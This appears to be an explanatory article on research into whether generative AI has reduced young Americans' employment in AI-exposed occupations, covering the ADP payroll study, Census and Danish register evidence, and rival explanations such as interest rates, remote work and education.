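The researchers rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups with similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of people. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth of occupations contained 38% of the sample's workers and the least exposed fifth contained 6%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, which updates the study's main results.

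If a company with 500 employees becomes an ADP client, ADP's files gain 500 workers who are not new hires. To avoid counting them as new jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. This rule excludes start-ups and firms that closed, but the results were similar when the researchers dropped it. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap with the same worker's most recent or next recorded occupation. Errors in occupation codes are less likely to come to light than errors in the headcount, because nobody's pay depends on the code.

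They then split the workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and track employment for each combination of age and exposure from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This method doesn't require anyone at ADP or its client firms to judge how AI affected employment.

### The 19% gap

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore list as their first fact that they see no widespread loss of jobs to AI, which agrees with executives' reports in the firm surveys.

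By contrast, employment of the youngest workers (ages 22–25) fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The table shows these changes as approximate headcounts, based on this age group's 7.4% share of the dashboard's sample and the paper's figure that 57% of the group worked in the more exposed occupations.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | Change | June 2026 |
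|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 194,000 | −11% | 173,000 |
| Less exposed occupations | 146,000 | +10% | 161,000 |
| Both | 340,000 | −2% | 334,000 |

If young people's employment in the more exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would have reached about 213,000. It reached 173,000, which leaves a shortfall of about 40,000 jobs within the sample. As a share of where employment would have been, the gap is

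$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%. The growth rates differ by 21 percentage points, but the gap is 19% because the researchers measure it against the higher level that employment would have reached, 110 for every 100 jobs at the start.

Only about half of this shortfall is a fall in employment. The rest is growth that the exposed occupations would have had if they had kept pace, as in the version of the insurance office that would otherwise have expanded to 105. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their own summary of the revision, gives the 11% and the 10% in a footnote, so someone who sees only the headline figure may conclude that a fifth of young people's jobs in these occupations disappeared.

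Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, keeping pace with that of their less exposed peers. If programming were simply in decline, one might expect 45-year-old programmers to suffer too, although a hiring slowdown would mostly spare people who already have a job.

The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, in a smaller set of firms that they could follow back to 2018. Employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11 to 25 points. The difference was about 5 points for workers aged 26–30, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and close to zero for those aged 35–40.

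Some of the detail on the dashboard would be very hard to get from a household survey. Among software developers and customer service representatives, both in the most exposed group, employment of the youngest workers fell considerably while that of older workers grew. Among stock clerks, who have little exposure, age made hardly any difference. Among home health aides, employment grew more for the youngest workers than for older ones.

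### Hiring, kinds of use and pay

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Payroll files record both, since a name appears when someone starts and disappears when they leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. The employment gap between the two sets of occupations opened because hiring of young workers slowed more in the more exposed ones. This is consistent with recruiters telling the Minneapolis Fed that AI was holding back new jobs without causing layoffs, and with British executives expecting most of their reductions to come from hiring fewer people.

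The researchers then separated occupations by how people use AI in them. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by task and estimates how often users hand a task over entirely or work on it with Claude. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. The association shrank steadily with age and was under one point for workers in their forties. In occupations where people mostly used AI alongside their own work, young people's employment showed no such decline, and employment of workers aged 41–49 grew slightly faster.

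This pattern is more informative than exposure alone, because AI is likely to reduce employment more where it does the whole task. However, the index covers users of one company's chatbot, who may use AI differently from other people in the same occupations.

To explain why the young might suffer most, the researchers distinguish between knowledge learned from books and written procedures and knowledge gained on the job. New graduates mainly offer the first kind, which AI systems can reproduce well. A comparison across occupations gave some support to this idea. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely most on formal knowledge, while older people's grew faster in those that rely most on experience.

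Base pay moved much less than employment. Its growth hardly differed by age or exposure, except that it was slightly slower in exposed jobs for workers who stayed with the same firm. The data exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and stock awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so the researchers could have missed some adjustment in pay.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

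The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* became known for a relative fall of 13%, based on data to July 2025. The November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised the figure to 16% with data to September, and the 2026 revision gives 19%. The measure changed between versions, so the three figures should not be read as a steady rise of three points at a time.

The figures of 13% and 16% are estimates that control for whatever happened to each firm as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company loses a big contract. Its young programmers go from 100 to 70, and its young warehouse staff go from 100 to 80. The control treats the fall of 20% as the company's general trouble and looks only at how the programmers did relative to their colleagues:

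$$1 - \frac{0.70}{0.80} = 0.125$$

The number of young programmers fell by 30%, but the estimated relative decline is 12.5%. Comparing workers within the same company helps avoid blaming AI for job losses caused by a lost contract. It can also remove part of AI's effect, for example if a company that automates its work stops hiring in every department.

The 19% comes from the simpler calculation above, without firm controls. The authors now prefer it because it requires "no modeling choices" and because the estimates with firm controls turned out more sensitive to how they prepared the data. The same calculation gave 15% for July 2025, so the comparable change is from 15% to 19%.

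The gap widened by about 15 points in the 32 months from ChatGPT's release to July 2025 and by about four points in the next 11 months. That is an average of a little under half a point a month in the first period and somewhat more than a third of a point a month in the second. Rounding makes the difference between those rates uncertain, but the gap clearly didn't start to grow much faster, even though AI systems improved a great deal during the second period.

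A Dallas Fed article confused these measures, describing the 13% as a decline in employment since 2022 and giving the study's sample as 25 million workers. The 13% was a decline relative to less exposed workers in the same firms. According to the study's November version, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% by September 2025. The 25 million is close to the total number of people at ADP's client firms, which is several times larger than the sample.

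### The same question in government records

The ADP files cover only firms that buy ADP's services, so findings from them should be checked against data on other employers. American employers, whichever payroll company they use, send wage records for each worker to state agencies every quarter. The agencies pass these records to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to link workers to employers, according to the think tank Equitable Growth.

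*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses tables built from linked records of this kind to study workers aged 22 to 24. The records have no occupation codes, so they don't show which of an insurer's employees are programmers and which are receptionists. Tucker therefore compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed their work was to AI.

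Hiring of young workers in the most exposed fifth of these combinations dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their statistically adjusted employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, to mid-2025, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The same association appeared across most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth.

The Stanford figure closest in date is 15%, for July 2025. The two numbers measure different things, but if AI were the cause, we would expect Tucker's to be smaller, because it uses industry totals that mix exposed jobs with unexposed ones.

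Tucker also found that the hiring rate for young people had largely recovered by early 2025, and attributes the recovery to a smaller young workforce. The rate can recover in this way while the number of young people hired stays lower. Suppose insurers in one state employ 1,000 people aged 22 to 24 and hire 300 people of that age each year, a rate of 30%. If their young workforce falls to 880 and the rate returns to 30%, they hire 264 a year, 36 fewer than before.

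Tucker's study shares a weakness with the Stanford one, since some of the differences between industries seem to go back to the start of the pandemic. But it shows that the pattern isn't limited to ADP's clients. Its records also cover small firms, which are mostly missing from the ADP sample.

### Firms that advertise for people to install AI

Neither study observes whether a particular firm uses AI. ADP removes its clients' names from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match firms with outside information about their software. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but it is weak evidence about any one employer.

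Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job adverts to identify firms that had adopted generative AI. They searched 198.8 million American adverts for words connected with the technology and found them in 603,152. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to bring generative AI into a firm's own work, and counted any firm that had posted at least one of these as an adopter. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the 281,000 firms in the sample but 16% of its jobs.

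The employment figures come from LinkedIn profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs, so they aren't administrative records. People write their own profiles, and some forget to update them or inflate their titles, so the data still have some of the problems with memory and motive. The economists downloaded the data again in April 2026 to catch late updates. But the profiles let them follow about 65 million workers by seniority and employer since 2015 without asking them what AI did to jobs.

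From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed almost the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It began falling at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years.

A firm that adopts AI may also be struggling or expanding for other reasons, so the economists compared juniors with seniors in the same firm as well. Suppose that over some period an adopter's junior staff shrink by 7% and its senior staff grow by 4%, while at other firms junior staff stay level and senior staff grow by 2%. Then

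$$(-7 - 4) - (0 - 2) = -9$$

The first bracket is how much worse juniors did than seniors at the adopter, and the second is the same difference at other firms. The calculation removes the second because it probably has nothing to do with adoption. With the real data, this method also gave a decline of about 9%.

Junior employment began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, but many of them posted their first advert for AI staff much later, some as late as March 2025. The economists favour the explanation that firms cut back on juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, though they can't test it directly. They also tracked employment at each firm relative to the date of its first advert. Junior employment showed no unusual movement in the two years before the advert, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years.

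As in the payroll study, most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Junior staff at the adopters were less likely to leave than those at other firms, which partly offset the drop in hiring. The decline was largest in occupations with high exposure scores. At adopting firms, adverts for junior posts became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do, while adverts for senior posts did not. This is evidence of what happened within the jobs, which headcounts alone can't provide.

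The adoption measure misses every firm whose staff use chatbots without a specialist to install them. These firms end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

### Asking Danish workers about use and looking up the rest

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they use AI and took the rest of their data from government registers. Denmark's national statistics office can send a survey to every resident's official digital mailbox.

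The researchers chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can clearly save time: teachers, journalists, legal staff, accountants, financial advisers, software developers, office clerks, and people who work in marketing, human resources, IT support and customer support. For each occupation, they drew workplaces at random from the registers and invited all the workers there in that occupation. They sent 115,000 invitations in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024. In the second round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces replied, about 22% of those invited.

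The survey covered what no register records, such as whether people used a chatbot at work, how often, how much time it saved, whether it had created new tasks, and whether their employer encouraged it. Statistics Denmark then matched the answers to monthly data on each person's earnings, hours and occupation, which go back to 2008. The pay data come from the tax authorities, so they don't depend on people's own reports, which may exaggerate the time a chatbot saves.

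The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The earlier years matter because Danish chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. In an invented example, an office worker who later takes up chatbots earns 46,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT, and a colleague who doesn't earns 42,000. Two years later they earn 48,300 and 44,100. Both have had a 5% rise, so the estimated effect is zero. A survey taken only at the end would find that users earn almost 10% more, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

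This comparison is also closer than the one between programmers and electricians, because it is between accountants who use chatbots and accountants who don't. An event that hits all accountants equally can't create a false effect. The results could still mislead if users differ from non-users in a way that began to affect their pay or hours only after 2022.

The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero. For the average user, the confidence intervals excluded effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark's usual 37-hour full-time week, 2% is about 45 minutes. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among daily users, people who reported large time savings or people whose employers had invested in chatbots.

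Humlum and Vestergaard then turned from workers to workplaces, and this part of their evidence is the most relevant to the Stanford findings. Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations had fallen, much as in the United States. Exposure scores alone would have shown only that fall, but the researchers had also asked about employers' policies, so they could check whether it was larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They found that it was not, and that those workplaces had no unusual change in employment, total wages, hiring or departures, including among young workers.

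This result conflicts with the American study of job adverts, in which junior employment fell at adopting firms in particular. The two studies define adoption very differently. An American firm counted as an adopter if it had sought specialists to build AI into its operations, which fewer than 4% of firms had done. In Denmark, 43% of the workers were in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and a manager can encourage chatbots without reorganising any jobs. Both results could be right if only the deeper kind of adoption reduces junior hiring. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

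The registers did show that by December 2024 chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, often IT support or clerical work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed people. AI may have helped them do work they weren't trained for, or they may have been ambitious people who would have moved anyway. Too few people moved to change the average.

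The surveys recorded changes that the registers couldn't. In workplaces that encouraged AI use and provided their own chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces that supported AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output or spotting homework that pupils had written with it. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their recorded hours stayed the same. An economist with only the survey might have expected the reported time savings to show up as fewer hours or higher pay.

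The survey even asked users whether chatbots had affected their earnings. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research, reports that 98% said there had been no effect, and the register data match their answers. Researchers can rarely compare people's judgments about how AI has affected them with an independent estimate, as they could here. But this is an easy test, because someone who had never thought about the question would also answer that nothing had changed. A harder and more useful test would be whether workers whose earnings AI had changed could tell by how much.

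## Whether the payroll patterns show an effect of AI

Payroll records show that young Americans' employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen behind, but they don't show why. The Stanford study compares occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, which also differ in many other ways. Jed Kolko's Brookings analysis lists several that could also explain the pattern, including over-hiring during the pandemic, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers.

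An invented case shows how a confounder like this can look like an effect of AI. Suppose AI has changed nobody's job, but remote work has cut young people's employment by 20% in every job that people can do from home. If that covers 80% of the jobs in the AI-exposed group and 10% of those in the comparison group, difference-in-differences gives

$$(0.8 \times -20) - (0.1 \times -20) = -14$$

The method attributes a loss of 14 percentage points to AI when the true figure is zero. A sample of 4.6 million workers would make this estimate very precise, but it would still be wrong.

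Researchers usually respond by adding controls, which means comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that are similar on the confounding factor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for workers aged 22–25. The table shows how much lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

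| Control | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether people could do the job from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

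Only the control for degrees makes a large difference. The rows where the estimate barely changes are weaker evidence than they look, because a control can't remove a confounder that researchers have measured badly.

### Interest rates and the start of the decline

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) use more than 238 million American job adverts to show that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment started to fall in November because employers were no longer replacing people who left, and that the overlap with ChatGPT's release was a coincidence. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of capital.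 These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations and less than 2% of those in the least exposed.

They also think AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. Nearly half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build its chatbot technology into their own software in March 2023, and released a version with privacy guarantees for businesses that August.

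Both authors work for Google, Curto Millet as its chief economist, and a company that sells AI benefits if the public blames something else for lost jobs. But in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found similar timing in state unemployment insurance records. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of claiming benefits than others. The gap began to narrow in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's launch, when growing use of AI should have pushed it up.

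Frank and colleagues also tested the interest-rate explanation. When they left interest rates out of their statistical model, exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's launch. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Fed's policy rate, the months after the launch explained almost nothing more. But rates climbed and stayed high over much the same period in which AI spread, so the model can't easily separate their effects. The claims data also miss many of the people who matter here, because graduates who are never hired usually can't file a claim, and the Stanford gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Frank and colleagues tried to cover these graduates with LinkedIn profiles, and found that months before the launch, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

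Microsoft's AI Economy Institute also supported Frank's work, and one co-author works at Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles. Several team members, including Frank, list an affiliation with the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs, so the disagreement isn't simply between separate groups of researchers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied to the interest-rate argument in February. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to monetary policy, and found that AI-exposed occupations react less than average. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But the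 research dates from 2020, so those tasks can hardly be the ones suited to chatbots. The estimates are also a weak basis for the Stanford reply, because they come from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't separate young workers from old ones. The control for interest rates may have left the gap unchanged because it measures the wrong thing.

Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and started to fall. If expensive credit were the main cause, the gap should at least have stopped growing by 2026, unless the full effect takes years to appear.

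In the February reply, the authors also reported that, with controls for what happened to each firm as a whole, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. They conceded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The later date partly answers the objection about speed, since companies had by then been able to buy business versions of these tools for some months. But the headline gap of 19% is measured from November 2022, so it includes a period in which the authors don't attribute the whole decline to AI.

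Firms could have cut hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested for the companies they studied. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that counts against this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but they didn't change their hiring plans.

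Adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 after a hiring boom, and in the same year a tax change made American firms spread deductions for development costs over five years. These events can't fully explain the Stanford estimate, because it hardly changes when the researchers exclude computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

### Why a hiring freeze looks like a problem of the young

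The Stanford authors treat the continued growth in experienced workers' employment as evidence against these rival explanations. Iscenko and Curto Millet show that this evidence is weaker than it seems. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year. After the year, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have arrived, so the 22–25 group is 25% smaller. The older groups stay the same size because each has taken in workers from the group below.

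A total freeze isn't necessary. Suppose everyone enters the occupation at 22, and that from November 2022 firms take on 21% fewer new workers. By June 2026, 43 months later, the shortfall among those aged 22–25 would be

$$0.21 \times \frac{43}{48} \approx 0.19$$

since the whole group turns over in 48 months. Workers over 35 would be unaffected. A moderate and lasting slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, would therefore produce the Stanford age pattern.

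This weakens the evidence from the age gap but doesn't explain why hiring slowed more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere. If AI mainly replaces beginners, adverts for junior posts should have fallen more than adverts for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel, and Frank and colleagues cite researchers at the New York Fed who found the same. Adverts are an imperfect guide to hires, though, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that firms cut their hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to keep the group's size steady, but did not do so for other workers. Brynjolfsson's team also found a similar divergence among 18–21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where people in exposed and unexposed jobs start work at more similar ages, so the arithmetic of ageing should affect them more equally.

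### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of what other studies attribute to AI is due to remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and teach. Occupations rank similarly on exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, with a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and janitors are near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure predicted similar falls in the share of hires going to junior workers. An occupation two standard deviations higher on either scale had a junior share about five percentage points lower by 2025. When both were included in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was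 often indistinguishable from zero.

They also looked at which employers had actually adopted remote work. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations. That is better evidence than an exposure score. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI later, so this comparison may include some of AI's effect.

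Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data and replicated their model as closely as they could on the ADP records. They found almost the reverse of Lambert and Schindler's result. With both factors in the model, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior share of hires 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2019, while remote work had a small positive coefficient. The two teams used different samples and defined juniors differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. The rankings of occupations by AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.77, so only about 40% of the variation in one is independent of the other, and modest differences in the data can change which factor appears to explain the decline.

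In the Stanford version, the coefficient on AI exposure was already −0.64 in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, so more than 40% of the 2025 figure can't be an effect of ChatGPT.

Jobs that people can't do from home offer a cleaner test of AI's effect. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, for example, work on site and have relatively high AI exposure. Among on-site occupations, too, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work can't directly explain that, though it may still be the larger factor among office professionals.

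In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to automate. If he is right, part of the dispute over whether remote work or AI is responsible has no answer, because the effect of AI depended on the earlier shift to remote work.

Schindler works at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, which helped to fund the study. The institute's founder, Larry Ellison, also co-founded Oracle, a large supplier of computing for AI. Lambert and Schindler say their finding is grounds for optimism because firms can learn to train people remotely. They add that the finding covers only the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025 and doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on work.

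### Education

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree roughly halves the Stanford gap. In the alternative sample of firms followed only since 2021, the same control reduces the gap from about 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. This is the most serious result against the AI explanation in the Stanford paper's tables.

Whether to control for an occupation's share of graduates depends on what that share represents. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, or employers need fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, then education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so a high share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable to it. In that case the control removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and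 colleagues therefore present the two figures as a range, from about 9 to 18 points.

The detailed results don't clearly favour either side. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and AI exposure made little difference, which looks like a bad market for graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this gap extends to workers up to age 30. Worse schooling for graduates can't explain a gap among people in jobs that mostly don't require a degree.

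Frank and colleagues give another reason to suspect a general slump in the graduate job market. Recent graduating classes were under-represented in well-paid jobs as well as in AI-exposed ones, and the pattern was, if anything, more regular for pay than for AI exposure.

### The recessions of 2001 and 2008

Researchers can also apply today's exposure scores to years before generative AI existed. If the industries scored as exposed also lost young workers then, the scores must reflect something besides AI.

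*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same Census Bureau wage records as Tucker. It compares 22–24-year-olds with 35–44-year-olds, both in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others, using 21 states whose records go back far enough. The table gives changes in log points, which are close to percentages when the changes are small.

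| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative decline of the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers, minus the same gap for older workers. It is nearly the same in all three periods. One plausible reason is that the industries with high exposure scores today include software and finance, which were at the centre of the crashes of 2001 and 2008.

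Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier periods but not since 2022, although their small gain is too imprecise to count for much. The years since 2022 also didn't include a recession like the earlier ones. To test whether such a gap could arise in ordinary times, Meng and Chen ran the calculation on 30 placebo periods between 2004 and 2019, all outside the 2007–2009 recession. Nearly all the results fell between −8 and +8, so −17.8 is well outside the usual range. Something unusual happened to young workers in these industries, but a recession was enough to cause it in the past.

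Meng and Chen next shuffled the exposure labels at random, 999 times. When any industry could receive any label, almost no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. When they shuffled only within broad sectors, so that a finance industry could swap labels only with another finance industry, about 12% of shuffles did. The gap may therefore largely reflect differences between sectors, with exposure inside a sector adding little that these records can detect. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates was also too weak to rule out monetary policy as an explanation.

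Results also vary with the exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, and in each, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. In the official household survey, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of 12.7 log points for July 2025 to September 2026 with the main score, but only about 7.5 with two others, which is within the margin of error. The same survey showed hardly any gap before July 2025, which would fit an effect of the much stronger recent AI systems better than an effect of the 2022 rate rises. But the estimate drops to 2 log points when each combination of occupation and state counts equally, so it is weak evidence.

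Both authors are at New York University, and they disclose that they used AI tools to draft text and write analysis code. They added many of the comparisons, including the historical one, after seeing their main results, and they label these exploratory.

### How much drift would explain the gap

In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not follow parallel trends before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic hit in-person work. That gain was gone by November 2022, and by June 2026 the most exposed occupations had lost another 17 points.

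Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed a way to handle such cases in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). Instead of asking whether the assumption holds, researchers ask how badly it would have to fail before the result disappeared. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have existed in month $t$ without AI. One version of the method assumes that, after the launch,

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le M \times (\text{largest monthly change before the launch})$$

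Researchers who set $M = 0$ assume that the trends are exactly parallel, while those who set $M = 1$ allow the groups to drift apart after the launch as fast as they ever did before it. They raise $M$ until the range of possible effects includes zero. The finding is more fragile if this happens at a lower value of $M$.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't use this method, but their rounded figures allow a crude version. From mid-2020 to November 2022 the exposed group lost 13 points in about 29 months, or 0.45 a month. Using that average in place of the largest monthly change, the drift allowed over the next 43 months at $M = 1$ is

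$$0.45 \times 43 \approx 19$$

The actual loss was 17 points, so the data are compatible with no effect of AI once $M$ reaches only about 0.9. A full calculation would use the largest monthly change and allow for sampling error, and both would lower that threshold. On average, the relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT's launch than before it.

The Stanford economists argue that the earlier decline was a pandemic boom unwinding, which should have stopped once employment in the exposed occupations was back at its 2018–2019 level. It reached that level in late 2022 and kept falling. This is a good argument, but it depends on a judgement about what ended in 2022, and the bound shows how much that judgement affects the result. If the unwinding was over, all 17 points need a new cause, but if the earlier decline reflected something more lasting, such as remote work or a weaker market for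 graduates, most of them may not.

### Checks on the ADP sample

Even a well-identified effect among ADP's clients might not hold for the whole country. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey, allows a comparison up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was −2.2 points in that survey and −13.2 in the ADP sample. The survey's confidence interval, −5.5 to +1.1, includes zero and excludes the ADP figure.

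The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, while ADP shows a small gap in the opposite direction. ADP's sample overrepresents the sectors with large gaps, but weighting its sector results by the national mix of young workers only reduces its overall gap from about 13 points to 11.

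Some of the difference comes from how the survey is weighted. The Census Bureau revised its population weights for 2024 to better account for immigration, and counting respondents without weights doubles the survey's gap to 4.7 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the pattern's direction is consistent but its size "appears specific to the ADP sample".

The size of the decline also depends on how the researchers handled missing job titles, though the pattern is the same with every method. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with their chosen way of filling in the titles, by 8% when they left the gaps unfilled, and by 7% when they filled them using only a worker's earlier records.

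The within-firm estimates behind the original 13% headline have changed more. Under the August 2025 rules for selecting firms, the decline in the current data is only about 5% for the most exposed fifth, which is not statistically significant, and about 12% for the next most exposed fifth, which is. An effect of AI should normally be larger where exposure is higher, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the reversed order could be chance. Under looser rules that admit more firms, both declines are significant, at roughly 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next.

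### What the Stanford authors now claim

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered whether AI caused the changes and wrote in August 2026 that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". They call their findings descriptive, not causal, and acknowledge that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some trends began before ChatGPT, the gaps are smaller in national surveys, and the estimates with firm controls are sensitive.

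The authors also have potential conflicts of interest. ADP supplied the data, supports the Stanford lab as a corporate affiliate and funds a separate research project there. It is allowed to review the paper, but only to protect confidential information. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which advises businesses on using AI. It isn't obvious which result would suit either company.

They still think AI may be playing a meaningful part, and give several reasons. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against monetary policy as the cause, but not against remote work or a slump in graduate hiring. The exposed occupations fell below their pre-pandemic position, which counts against a simple correction of the boom. Government records show a similar pattern by age and industry, but this confirms only the decline, not its cause, and Meng and Chen found equally large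 declines in the same kind of records after 2001 and 2008.

The last and strongest reason to attribute the pattern to AI is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they work alongside it. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that difference, but it is still only a correlation across occupations. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the official household survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

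## What a finding of no effect rules out

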